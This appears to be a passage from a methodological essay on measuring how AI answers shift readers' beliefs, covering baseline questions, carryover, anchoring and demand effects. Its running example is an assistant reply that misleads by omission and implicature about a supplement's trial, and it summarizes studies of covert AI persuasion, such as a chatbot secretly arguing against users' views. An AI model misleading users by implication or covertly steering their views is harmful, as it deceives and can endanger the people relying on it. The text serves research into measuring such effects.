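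Because six studies can easily miss a modest distortion, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) repeated four of the six and added two other experiments from the literature in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. They recruited 13,163 American adults through AmeriSpeak, a panel that selects its members by random sampling, and through Prolific and Lucid, online services that people join on their own. Each participant took part in all six experiments, answering the main question once in two experiments, picked at random for that person, and twice in the other four.

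In three of the experiments, the researchers gave different groups different information. In one, they told some participants that foreign aid makes up about 1 percent of the federal budget. In another, they told some participants that Democrats tend to favor importing prescription drugs from Canada and Republicans tend to oppose it, and measured how much this widened the gap between the views of the two parties' supporters. In the third, they described genetically modified organisms (GMOs) favorably to some participants and unfavorably to others. The table gives each effect without a baseline and then with one, in points on a 0 to 100 scale.

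| Experiment | AmeriSpeak | Prolific | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid | 8.9 → 6.5 | 11.1 → 6.8 | 6.3 → 5.6 |
| Drug imports | 12.5 → 5.5 | 9.6 → 7.2 | 11.0 → 7.7 |
| GMOs | 16.2 → 12.9 | 18.0 → 16.2 | 14.4 → 12.4 |

The effect was smaller with a baseline in all nine cases, though only three of the differences were statistically significant on their own. The other three experiments compared two versions of a question, such as one about spending on "welfare" and one about spending on "assistance to the poor". People in the repeated design answered both versions, and the effect was smaller in seven of nine cases. The two exceptions came from an experiment about the location of a clinic for opioid addiction.

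Jordan and colleagues combined all 18 results and estimated that asking first reduced effects by 20 percent (95 percent confidence interval 11.5 to 28.5 percent). The estimate was 21 percent for the three experiments in the table, which most resemble a test of an AI's answer. The reduction did not differ clearly between the three sources of participants, although the typical Prolific member took far more surveys than the typical AmeriSpeak member.

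Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking first in most cases, because a baseline roughly halved the random error in their estimates. In a later version of the paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, they recommend it for "many" practical uses.

McDonald and Hanmer found the opposite distortion. In their first study, 1,969 Americans gave their opinions on whether Washington, D.C., should become a state. Some answered once, after reading one argument. Others answered before reading anything and again after each of two arguments. A reminder that residents of the capital pay federal taxes raised support by 5.6 percentage points among people who answered once and 9.5 points among people who answered repeatedly. A reminder that the capital's officials had been involved in corruption scandals lowered support by 2.2 and 9.2 points,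 respectively. Neither difference between the designs was significant at the 5 percent level.

The second study, with 2,002 people, produced a much larger gap. Nearly everyone initially wanted the government to negotiate lower drug prices. An argument that this could limit access to new medicines reduced support by 23 points among those who answered once and by 51 points among those who answered repeatedly.

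Neither study included people who answered repeatedly without reading an argument, so some of the extra movement could be drift, but drift is unlikely to explain a gap of 28 points. McDonald and Hanmer's explanation is that asking again after presenting new information invites people to revise their opinion. Their participants also could only favor or oppose the policy. Someone who wanted to acknowledge a good argument without abandoning her view could not move a little, as she could have on a scale from 0 to 100.

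Jordan and colleagues had a re-asked control group, larger samples and more topics, so their result is the better guide to a typical survey experiment. But because the results conflict, researchers who ask for a baseline and measure a shift of 12 points should not correct it to 15 by dividing by 0.8. The 20 percent reduction is an average over particular topics and questions, and asking first might enlarge the effect in other circumstances.

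### Do people remember what they said?

In the three experiments with different information, Jordan and colleagues also asked people in the repeated design whether their opinion had changed since the earlier question. About 70 percent had given the same answer both times. Of the rest, only 39 percent correctly described how their answer had changed, while half thought it hadn't changed and 11 percent thought it had moved in the opposite direction. People who remember their earlier answers this poorly would have trouble appearing consistent even if they wanted to.

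Asking first reduced effects by 54 percent among participants who correctly described whether and how their opinions had changed, and by only 2 percent among everyone else. This seems to point to consistency pressure, but Jordan and colleagues warn that sorting participants by accuracy may have created the pattern. Participants whose opinions had not changed only had to say so, while those influenced by the information had to notice the change and get its direction right. The accurate group would then contain too few people whom the information had influenced, and would show a small effect even if nobody cared about consistency.

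The researchers also varied the number of survey items between the two questions. If memory of the first answer caused the shrinkage, a longer gap should have reduced it. Instead, effects shrank further, by a little over 1 percent of the average effect for each additional item. This may be because longer gaps contained more of the other experiments, which could have taught participants to expect repeated questions. Most participants finished the whole survey in 5 to 10 minutes, so the result is weak evidence about a gap of days.

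### Showing people two versions in turn

Besides asking for a baseline estimate, some experimenters show every participant both versions of a text. Half might read the original reply about the supplement, estimate the probability, then read the corrected reply and estimate it again, while the other half would read the corrected reply first. The experimenters can then compare each person's responses to the two versions, but reading the first can affect how someone responds to the second, which statisticians call *carryover*.

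The supplement shows how large this error can be. Suppose that in the first round, readers of the original reply average 55 and readers of the corrected reply average 10, a difference of 45 points. In the second round, readers of the correction also average 10, but readers of the original average 12, because they already know from the correction that nobody in the trial was taking blood pressure tablets. The difference is now 2 points, so the average over both rounds is 23.5, about half the true effect.

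Liu and Zhang (2026), two researchers at Peking University, work out the general rule in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*. If *τ* is the true effect and *δ* is the gap between the average carryover in the two orders, then

*first-round difference = τ*

*second-round difference = τ + δ*

*average of both rounds = τ + δ/2*

Here *τ* is 45 and *δ* is −43, so the average is 45 − 21.5 = 23.5. Carryover doesn't bias the average if it is equally large in both orders, because *δ* is then zero. But it clearly differs between correcting someone before showing her the misleading text and correcting her afterward.

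Researchers often check whether the carryover gap, *δ*, differs significantly from zero and average the two rounds if it doesn't. Liu and Zhang show that this check usually has less statistical power than the test for the effect itself. Their example is Clifford and colleagues' welfare experiment, which used a three-point scale. That sample gives an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 points, but a carryover gap would have to reach 0.34 points to have the same chance of being detected. When Liu and Zhang altered the data to add a gap of 0.20, the check did not detect it.

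Choosing the analysis according to this check also makes the result look more certain than it is. A 95 percent confidence interval should contain the true effect in 95 percent of experiments. In calculations based on the welfare experiment, the intervals from this procedure contained the true effect 92.4 percent of the time with no carryover gap, and as little as 43.3 percent of the time with a gap of 0.19 points.

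Liu and Zhang instead ask how large the gap would have to be to overturn the finding. If *t* is the estimated effect divided by its *standard error*, the typical size of its random error, then the smallest gap that would make a significant effect no longer significant is

*2 × (1 − 1.96 / |t|)*

times the estimated effect. An estimate six times its standard error could withstand a gap up to 1.35 times its own size. In the eight papers where they could estimate both quantities, the gap averaged 0.35 times the effect, while the average needed to overturn the finding was 1.17 times. The direction of the effects was therefore usually safe, though their size might not be.

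These formulas do not cover an experiment where everyone answers the same baseline question and then reads only one text. Liu and Zhang think carryover is easier to dismiss there because both groups have the same history. That is reasonable if the question affects both groups alike, but not if it changes how people interpret the reply, since only one group reads a reply.

Asking for a probability first may inflate or shrink the measured shift in belief. A large shift is still good evidence that the reply changes beliefs, but a result near zero is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Suppose the measured shift is 12 points with a standard error of 2. Random error accounts for at most about 4 of those points, so asking first would have to add another 8 before the evidence for a shift disappeared. Now suppose the measured shift is 2 points with a standard error of 1.5, which puts the top of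 the confidence interval at about 5. If asking first halved the shift, the reply could be raising belief in a false claim by almost 10 points among ordinary users, who aren't asked first.

### Why political opinions may not settle the matter

The experiments by Clifford, Jordan and their colleagues tested messages that state their point outright. The baseline asks for a participant's opinion of a policy, such as foreign aid, and the message then gives a fact about it, such as that it makes up 1 percent of the budget. Answering the baseline question gives the participant no reason to notice that the message leaves something out. In the supplement experiment, the baseline asks about what the reply avoids saying, so it could alert participants to the omission.

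Many people also have some opinion of welfare or foreign aid before a survey begins, but few have thought about who took part in a supplement trial. For people who haven't, the baseline question may create the belief it is supposed to measure. They have less reason to defend a number they just made up, which would weaken consistency pressure, but the question may also influence them more.

An experiment could test whether asking first affects implied claims differently from stated ones. Researchers would write one reply that implies the trial included people taking blood pressure tablets and another that states it, and ask half the readers of each for a baseline probability before they read it. If the baseline reduced the shift by a fifth for the stated claim but by two-thirds for the implied one, anchoring and consistency could not explain the difference, since both apply to any claim. The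 question must have changed how readers interpreted the reply that only implied the claim.

### Numbers in the answer and on the screen

A participant can also anchor on a number that someone else supplies. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in 1974. They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among participants whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45 among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

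The two numbers differed by 55 points and the estimates by 20, so the estimates moved by about 36 percent of the difference between the numbers. AI answers often contain numbers, and credences are on the same scale as percentages. If the assistant mentioned that 98 percent of participants had completed the trial, some readers might give a higher probability that the trial included people taking blood pressure tablets merely because they had 98 in mind.

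The screen can also supply anchors, such as a slider's starting position or the mark that showed Wu and colleagues' participants their first estimates. A mark like that adds pressure to be consistent, because it reminds participants of the estimate they would be contradicting.

Researchers can test for anchoring by giving some participants an irrelevant number. The economists Alberto Cavallo, Guillermo Cruces and Ricardo Perez-Truglia used such a test in their work on how people form inflation expectations. If irrelevant numbers change people's estimates, part of their response to real statistics may be anchoring instead of learning.

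For the supplement, the experimenters might print "Session 12" above the reply for half of the readers and "Session 88" for the other half. Suppose the first group's probabilities average 53 percent and the second group's average 57. The session numbers differ by 76 and the averages by 4, so the anchoring effect is 4/76, or about 5 percent. At that rate, a "98 percent" in the reply would move someone from 50 to about 52.5. An experimenter who measured a shift of 15 points could be fairly confident that anchoring was not the main cause, unless a number inside the reply affects readers more than one above it.

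### When the number is part of the message

A number may well have a stronger pull when it comes up in conversation, because readers assume that a cooperative speaker mentions a number because it matters. On this account, a person who adjusts her estimate toward the number is inferring why the speaker mentioned it, as Grice's theory would predict, rather than making an arithmetic mistake. If so, some of what researchers call anchoring is implicature.

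Suppose the assistant had written, "About 70 percent of people who buy this supplement take other medicines. No interactions were reported in the manufacturer's trial." A reader might then give a probability of 70 percent that the trial included people taking blood pressure tablets. She may have copied the 70 from the answer. She may also have reasoned that the assistant would mention customers' medicines only if the trial had included people like them. If the experimenters replaced the 70 with 20, found that average credence fell, and subtracted the difference as anchoring, they would also subtract part of the misleading effect they wanted to measure.

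Tversky and Kahneman's wheel makes it hard to explain all anchoring this way, because participants could see that chance had chosen the number. The researchers may still have made the number seem informative by asking whether the true percentage was above or below it. In ordinary conversation, people ask whether a price is more or less than $65 only if $65 is plausible. That could explain some of the effect, but participants who had just watched the wheel spin had an obvious reason to ignore the number. It is reasonable to conclude that both processes exist, and that a number in an AI's answer can work through either.

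Showing the same number in two places would help to separate anchoring from inference. One group sees "Session 70" above the original reply, and another sees the reply with the sentence about 70 percent of buyers included. If only the second group's credence rises, readers probably drew an inference from the number. A third group could read a version of the sentence without the number, such as "Many people who buy this supplement take other medicines." If their credence rises just as much, the inference doesn't depend on the figure.

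### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to hide the first estimate. The experimenters leave the slider blank for the second question and don't let participants go back a page. This makes the measurement slightly less precise, because some people who haven't changed their minds will click a few points away from their earlier number, but showing them that number would probably distort the results more.

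Decoy claims make any single estimate harder to remember and the target claim less noticeable. A participant who has rated six statements about the trial will not read the reply looking only for blood pressure tablets. None of the decoys should concern the people in the trial, though, because a claim about their ages, for example, would encourage the participant to think about who took part and make the gap in the reply more obvious. Jordan and colleagues also suggest putting unrelated questions between the two estimates where there is room, though they found little benefit from separating the estimates alone.

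A gap of several days should do more to make people forget both their number and the question. It should fall between the baseline and the reply, with the second estimate still coming right after the reading. If the gap came after the reading, the experimenters would be measuring how much of the shift people retain. One drawback is that some participants won't come back, so the experimenters should assign people to groups only after they return, to keep these losses from making the groups differ. Opinions also change for unrelated reasons during the gap, which makes the baseline a poorer predictor of the second estimate and reduces the precision it adds. And a participant who looks up an invented supplement in the meantime may discover that it doesn't exist.

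Experimenters can instead replace the baseline with a related question. Asking how thoroughly supplement companies usually test their products would identify trusting and suspicious participants without mentioning blood pressure tablets. The answers will predict the later credence less well than a true baseline would, and the experimenters can't use them to calculate how much anyone's credence changed.

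### A group that answers only afterward

To find out whether the baseline question distorted the result, which none of these remedies shows, researchers must have some participants give only the later estimate. The *Solomon four-group design*, which the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed in 1949, includes such participants. Only half of the participants answer the baseline question, and within each half, researchers randomly choose who reads the reply. The later credences below are invented.

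| | Read the reply | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the baseline question | 50 | 41 | 9 |
| Did not answer it | 55 | 40 | 15 |

When people weren't asked for a baseline, the reply shifted their beliefs by 15 points (bottom row). When they were asked first, the shift was 9 points (top row), so the baseline question reduced the measured shift by 6 points. The two control averages differ by only 1 point, which means the question by itself barely changed what people believed. It changed how they responded to the reply. An ordinary experiment with a baseline and a control group would have produced only the top row, with no sign that the baseline question had reduced the shift.

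However, the difference between two differences is hard to estimate. Suppose each of the four groups has 250 people and the standard deviation of their credences is 30 points. The bottom row's difference then has a standard error of 2.7 points. The top row's standard error is about 1.3 points if adjusting for the baseline halves it, as it did for Jordan and colleagues. The 6-point gap between the rows has a standard error of 3 points, so it would be only just significant even with 1,000 participants. A reduction from 15 to 12 points would usually go undetected.

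Researchers should choose the main estimate before seeing the data and report both rows whatever the outcome. If the rows don't differ significantly, that doesn't show that the baseline did no harm, and it doesn't justify combining all four groups. Combining them on that basis would be the same mistake as letting a weak test for carryover decide the analysis.

The choice of main row depends on what the researchers want to know. A baseline usually gives them a better chance of detecting a shift, and they need one to count how many people's probabilities rose and how many fell. Asking only afterward can give a more accurate estimate of the shift's size, even though its random error is larger. Jordan and colleagues simulated a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, assuming that a baseline shrinks effects by 20 percent and halves the standard error. With about 400 participants, the estimate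 with a baseline was closer to the truth on average, but with about 1,600 the estimate without one was slightly closer.

For larger effects, asking only afterward becomes the more accurate choice with far fewer participants, because 20 percent of a large effect is a large error. Under the same assumptions, a 15-point shift with a standard deviation of 30 would reach that point at about 240 participants. For an implied claim, where the baseline question might remove much more than 20 percent of the effect, the main estimate should come from people who first see the question after reading the answer.

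## Demand effects

A *demand effect* occurs when participants change their responses to match what they think the researchers want. A participant who is asked the same question before and after reading an AI's answer can easily guess that the researchers want to know whether the answer changes her estimate. If she wants to be helpful, she may report a different probability the second time even though her belief has not changed.

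Suppose two women each think there is a 40 percent chance that a supplement trial included people taking blood pressure tablets. After reading an AI's answer, both report 50 percent. The first still believes 40 but gives the answer she thinks the experimenters want, while the second has been persuaded a little. The second might take the supplement with her own tablets, or tell a friend that the company has tested the combination. The first is no more likely to do either than before, but the experimenters see the same 10-point rise in both cases.

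Demand effects can shrink a measured shift as well as enlarge it. When a chatbot argues openly for a policy, participants can tell which change the researchers are looking for. With the supplement reply, they have to guess. One participant may raise her estimate because she thinks the researchers expect her to trust the assistant. Another may suspect a trick question and lower hers to show that the reply didn't fool her, which would hide part of a real shift.

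### Why a control group is only a partial remedy

Control participants may be just as eager to help. As with the effects of asking first, comparing the groups removes only what they share:

*measured shift = true shift + demand among readers − demand in the control group*

If the true shift is 15 points and the wish to help adds 6 points among readers but nothing in the control group, the measured shift is 21 points.

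De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, show how demand effects that differ between conditions can make an effect appear where there is none. In their example, a person decides how much of $10 to give to a stranger. She would naturally give $4 whether or not the stranger knew about her decision. But she gives $5 when the stranger knows, because she thinks the experimenter wants generosity, and nothing when the stranger doesn't know, because she thinks the experimenter wants selfishness. The experimenter therefore finds a difference of $5, although the true difference is zero.

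AI persuasion studies that use unrelated conversations as controls are vulnerable to demand effects. A person who has heard arguments against a conspiracy theory has reason to think the researchers expect her view of it to have changed, while a person who has spent the same time debating whether cats or dogs make better companions does not. It is much better to give the control group an altered version of the same reply, because everyone then sees an answer on the same subject and nobody knows that another version exists.

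### Telling participants the hypothesis

Researchers can test for demand effects by telling some participants the hypothesis. If people try to confirm whatever hypothesis they think is being tested, the measured effect should be larger among participants who were told.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether telling participants the purpose of a study changes their answers. They used five well-known political science designs with more than 12,000 people, recruiting three samples through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and two through the survey company Qualtrics. In one design, participants chose between two news items labeled with outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC. Some read nothing about the purpose, some got a hint, and some read that the researchers wanted to know whether people prefer outlets friendly to their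 own party. In another survey, one group read that the researchers expected people to prefer friendly outlets, and another read that the researchers expected people to prefer critical ones.

None of this information increased the experiments' effects. In the only borderline result, people who knew the hypothesis of the first news experiment were slightly less likely to confirm it. This result did not replicate in the second news experiment.

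Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the stated hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about going to war with a democracy and by 5 points, a borderline result, in one about welfare recipients. It made no detectable difference in the Qualtrics samples.

If some people work out the hypothesis without help, even the uninformed groups' results would contain demand effects. About a third of the people who were told nothing picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. Mummolo and Peterson therefore sorted participants by whether they had correctly guessed the hypothesis of the first experiment they took part in, then compared the two groups' effects in the second experiment. Sorting them by their guesses about the second experiment would have been misleading, because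 the version a person saw could influence her guess.

The effect was 6 points larger among the good guessers, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if the difference was real and came entirely from demand, it would have raised the overall effect by only two or three points, from about 18 to 21, because good guessers made up about 38 percent of the sample. A bias of that size would matter little in a study that measures a shift of 15 points, but it could account for all of a 3-point shift.

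### Were they paying attention?

In *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Gaurav Sood objects that people can't confirm a hypothesis they haven't noticed. When Mummolo and Peterson told participants the hypothesis, the share who could identify it later in the survey rose by at most 25 percentage points, and in the Qualtrics samples mostly by less than 10. If telling participants the hypothesis makes an extra 15 in every 100 aware of it, and each of them changes her answer by 10 points to please the researchers, the average changes by only 1.5 points, which is too small for most experiments to detect.

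In the same Mechanical Turk survey, people who read the hypothesis conformed to it only if they were also offered a bonus. Enough of them evidently understood the hypothesis to act on it when they had a reason to, although the offer may also have made them read more carefully. More recently, *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reported on 2,254 people recruited through Prolific. Information about the hypothesis significantly changed what they thought the study was testing, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed their generosity, moral judgments or attitudes toward a group.

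Inattention would also protect ordinary surveys from demand effects, since people who forget a stated hypothesis within minutes are unlikely to work out an unstated one. Experiments on AI answers have less of this protection, because someone who has argued with a chatbot for seven minutes knows what the conversation was about, and researchers often remove inattentive participants.

Other experiments have found larger demand effects. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers told participants the hypothesis. On average, responses moved toward the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, or about 6 points if credences have a standard deviation of 30 points. The results varied so widely that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.46 standard deviations against the hypothesis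 to 0.89 toward it, or −14 to 27 points. Subtracting the average effect from a new study's results is therefore an unreliable correction.

### Bounding the effect

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth propose a way to measure how much demand could affect the results of a particular experiment. The experimenters tell some participants that they expect higher answers than normal, and others that they expect lower ones. If these messages are at least as strong as the demand already in the experiment, the average answer without any demand lies between the two groups' averages.

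The experimenters do this for both readers and the control group. To find the smallest shift consistent with the data, they compare readers who were pushed down with control participants who were pushed up. For the largest, they do the reverse:

*lower bound = readers told "lower" − control told "higher"*

*upper bound = readers told "higher" − control told "lower"*

The average credences below are invented.

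| Group | Told "lower" | No message | Told "higher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the supplement reply | 52 | 55 | 57 |
| Control | 38 | 40 | 42 |

Without any message, the belief shift is 55 − 40 = 15 points. The lower bound is 52 − 42 = 10 and the upper bound is 57 − 38 = 19. Demand could have changed the size of the shift, but could not have caused all of it. Experimenters who only want to rule out that demand caused the whole shift can save money by running just the two groups used for the lower bound.

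The bounds depend on how strongly the messages are worded. De Quidt and colleagues used a strong wording, which began "You will do us a favor if you", and a weak one, which stated only what the researchers expected. The strong wording is more likely to exceed the hidden demand, but it produces wider bounds. If it moved readers to 46 and 63 and the control group to 33 and 48, the bounds would be −2 and 30, and the experimenters could no longer be sure that the reply had any effect.

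In seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, the researchers tested the method on 11 standard economics tasks, such as dividing money, taking risks and working for pay. With the strong wording, the two groups' averages differed by 0.25 to 1 standard deviation. The weak wording had much less effect. The version of the paper published in 2018 gives bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations across the 11 tasks and concludes that typical demand effects are probably modest. With a standard deviation of 30 points, 0.13 standard deviations is about 4 points, and the bounds on a belief shift would be about 8 points wide because the uncertainty in the two groups adds up.

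The method fails if many people do the opposite of what the researchers ask. De Quidt and colleagues checked this by measuring the same people's choices before and after a message, and found that only about 5 percent strictly defied it. The method also fails if participants are already more certain of what the researchers want than the message would make them. This risk is greater when a chatbot has argued for one side throughout a conversation than when a person is dividing $10.

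In experiments on credence, telling participants that the researchers expect people to give a higher probability also gives them a clue about the claim. A participant might reason that the researchers must find the reply convincing, or that they must have planted something misleading in it. Her real belief may then change, and the bounds would no longer contain the belief she would have had without the message. Showing the message after the reply, just before the second estimate, would at least stop it from changing how people read the reply.

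Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) used the strong wording in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* to test whether a dishonest experimenter could fake a result. People usually overpay for a small chance of winning and underpay for a near-certain one. The researchers asked some students to do them a favor by naming a lower price for a lottery ticket with a 10 percent chance of $10, and asked others to name a higher price for a ticket with a 90 percent chance. The first group still offered $1.74 for a ticket worth $1 on average, and the second still offered only $6.11 for a ticket worth $9. Such requests did not eliminate or reverse any real effect, in the laboratory or online. In the larger online samples, however, opposite requests created a false effect where the true one was zero. An experimenter testing a harmless AI answer on thousands of people faces the same risk,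 because even a small demand effect can be statistically significant in a sample that large.

### Do these results apply to AI answers?

Economists now worry less about demand effects than they once did. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026), de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson review the evidence and conclude that good experimental design is normally enough to address them, that bounding the effects works well where doubts remain, and that their impact is likely to be limited. However, they had already submitted a handbook chapter with the same abstract in December 2024, so these conclusions predate most of the large experiments on AI persuasion.

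A good design usually hides the hypothesis by showing each participant only one version of a task. Mummolo and Peterson similarly argue that survey participants have trouble confirming a hypothesis because they don't know what the other groups see. A before-and-after experiment removes much of that difficulty because each participant sees both halves of the comparison that seems to matter. The findings on demand effects are therefore less reassuring for experiments that ask twice than for those that ask once.

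In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers told some participants that a chatbot was trying to persuade them. This disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 of the British policy issues in the study, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. The consistency across issues is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical method pulls the estimates for individual issues toward their common average. Still, the result is hard to explain if people moved toward the chatbot's position to please the researchers, since a clearer statement of its purpose should then have made them move further. Participants may, however, have read the disclosure as a hint that they were supposed to resist.

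*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which researchers instructed an AI to either strengthen or weaken participants' views. Conversations meant to weaken views reduced participants' confidence for up to 21 days, but conversations meant to strengthen views did not increase it. A general wish to please would have moved confidence in both directions. However, people who already hold a strong view have little room to become more confident, which could explain part of the asymmetry.

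Hiding the purpose is a stronger test. Anthropic researchers gave 50 professional analysts a statistical task to complete with an AI agent, the Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA reports in *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* ("AI imperceptibly manipulates our decisions"). Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favor at each step. Among those who already had an opinion, 60 percent changed it when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6 percent when the agent agreed with them. The analysts may have assumed that they were meant to take the agent's advice, but they could not have been trying to confirm a hypothesis about persuasion, because nobody had told them about it. The result shows that an AI can influence people who don't know it is being tested for influence, but it doesn't show that people report their credences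 honestly, because the analysts were choosing methods.

None of these studies establishes how large demand effects could be in a before-and-after test of an AI's answer. An experimenter could do so by adding the messages described above to an ordinary design. Until someone does, readers can reasonably treat a shift of 15 points as mostly real and be suspicious of one below about 5 points.

### Disguising the purpose

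Experimenters can make a study's purpose harder to guess by giving participants a *cover story*, a false or incomplete account of the study. For example, political scientists have told participants that a study of racial attitudes was about people and places in the news. Experimenters could present the supplement experiment as a study of how clearly AI systems write, and include a few questions about clarity to make this believable.

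Mummolo and Peterson think such deception may often be unnecessary, because telling their participants the true hypothesis had little effect. Deception can also distort the result. A person who expects to rate the reply's clarity will focus on the writing and may overlook the gap the experimenters are studying. A true but vague description, such as "a study of how people read AI answers", avoids the lie and doesn't give participants an unusual task. Decoy claims also help hide the study's purpose.

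Experimenters might tell participants that there are no right or wrong answers and ask only for their honest opinions. In de Quidt and colleagues' model, this reduces the demand effect but does not remove it, because a participant weighs the instruction against her own guess about what the researchers want. Even so, if the average shift in reported probability falls from 15 points to 12 when people are asked for honesty, demand was probably increasing it.

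Paying participants for accuracy gives them a reason not to report a number they don't believe, but small payments may not outweigh their wish to help the experimenter. De Quidt and colleagues found little evidence that people were less sensitive to demand when their choices involved real rather than hypothetical money. They also estimated that participants in a task where they worked for pay valued pleasing the experimenter as much as a 20 percent rise in their pay rate.

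Paid participants can't look up the answers to questions about the near future. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) included some of these questions in a quiz where human and AI persuaders tried to influence participants' answers. Participants took the quiz on February 10, 2025, and the researchers determined the answers to the forecasting questions using data from February 24. This method doesn't work for a claim about who took part in a past trial.

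Researchers can also measure what people do. In one of their studies of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Donating costs participants money, unlike moving a slider, but they may still give a few pence just to look generous. A donation also reveals little about which factual claims a person believes.

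### Asking again later

A demand effect should be weaker when participants no longer connect the question with the AI's answer. The most convincing way to break that connection is a *disguised follow-up*. Days or weeks later, researchers invite participants to a seemingly unrelated survey, with a different title and layout, that includes the target claim among questions on other subjects. The control group has to receive the same survey. For the supplement, the survey might contain a dozen claims about health products. The disguise works less well for an invented product, because anyone who recognizes its name will remember where they saw it.

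Researchers more often use an ordinary follow-up, in which they openly ask the same question again, but this protects less against demand effects. Lin and colleagues used one in their 2025 *Nature* paper, which tested chatbots that argued for candidates in real elections. According to an AFP report in Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), a short conversation moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. In the United States, about a third of the effect remained a month later. The participants knew in advance that they would talk to an AI.

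People who moved their sliders only to be polite would have had little reason to do so again a month later. They might have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier answers, but Jordan and colleagues' participants often misremembered within minutes whether their answers had changed. The third of the change that remained is therefore good evidence that some people really changed their minds. The other two-thirds was not necessarily a demand effect, because people also forget arguments and hear new ones.

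A follow-up survey can limit how much of the first result demand effects could explain. Suppose the measured shift is 12 points immediately and 4 points a month later. If the later survey is free of demand effects and the real effect did not grow, at least 4 of the original 12 points were real, so demand effects accounted for at most 8.

Later surveys have sometimes found that much less than a third of the original effect remained. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. By the same reasoning, demand could account for up to 11 of the AI's 12.9 points, though a likelier explanation is that people forgot the arguments. The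 researchers also gave people a new chance to donate about four and a half months after the first, and detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

Whether a change in belief fades matters less when an AI answers a practical question than it does in politics. A person who asks whether a supplement is safe to take with her tablets may decide within the hour. If she really comes to hold a false belief, it can harm her even if it lasts only a day, so a follow-up that finds no change in belief a month later does not show that the answer was harmless.

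### Covert and open persuasion

Participants can't adjust their answers to suit the researcher if they don't know that anyone is trying to change their minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

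Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single conversation with overt persuasion moved them by 0.36. On a binary question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Only the people in the open conversation could tell what the researchers were after, but that may not explain the whole 20-point gap. The covert chatbot argued only when the policy came up, and many people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so some of its users probably met few arguments or none. Everyone in the open conversation spent it on the policy. The covert chatbot also couldn't press a point or answer every objection without revealing its purpose. Any effect it had in the first weeks had time to fade, whereas the open conversation came at the end.

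Demand effects would also have to be unusually strong to explain the whole gap, which is about 0.33 standard deviations. That is two and a half times the average width of de Quidt and colleagues' bounds, although their strong wording often had effects that large. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla themselves emphasize exposure. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into a debate about policy.

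Researchers could estimate how much of the gap comes from demand effects by giving two groups the open conversation and asking one of them about the policy in a disguised survey the next day. If that group's shift were close to 21 points, demand effects would explain little of the gap. Researchers could also count how often the covert chatbot had a chance to argue, and compare its effect per argument with that of the open conversation.

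Exposure is less of a problem when testing a single answer to a user's question, because the user raised the subject and will normally read the reply. The supplement experiment, in which everyone reads the answer, resembles that situation more closely than a forced debate resembles ordinary chatbot use.

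## Separating what an answer implies from what it says

An experiment can show that an answer changed readers' beliefs without showing which feature of the answer caused the change. Suppose readers of the supplement reply become 21 points more confident that the trial included people taking blood pressure tablets. The assistant's developers will want to know whether readers inferred this from the fact itself or from the assistant's decision to give that fact as its answer.

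### Three routes to a belief

The simplest route is *acceptance*, in which the assistant states a claim and the reader believes it. In the supplement example, readers can't come to believe the target claim this way because the reply doesn't state it.

A reader can also treat a stated fact as evidence for something else. She may infer from the lack of reported interactions that the company tests its products carefully, and so would have included people on common medicines in its trial. The lack of reports is actually slight evidence against this, because a trial without such people could not have found an interaction with their medicines. If she started at 40 percent and thought that a trial including them had a 10 percent chance of reporting an interaction, she should drop to 37.5 percent. But the experiment measures the conclusions readers draw, whether or not they are justified.

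The remaining route is *implicature*, the inference from the assistant's choice to answer her question with this fact and nothing else.

We can tell evidence from implicature by supposing that she had learned the same fact without anyone choosing to tell her, perhaps from a sheet of results left in a printer. She could still decide that the company is careful, but she could not reason that a helpful assistant would have warned her if no such people had taken part, because no assistant was answering her.

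If the fact itself misleads people, the assistant has to explain how little it proves or leave it out. If what the answer implies misleads them, a few words about what the assistant doesn't know may be enough.

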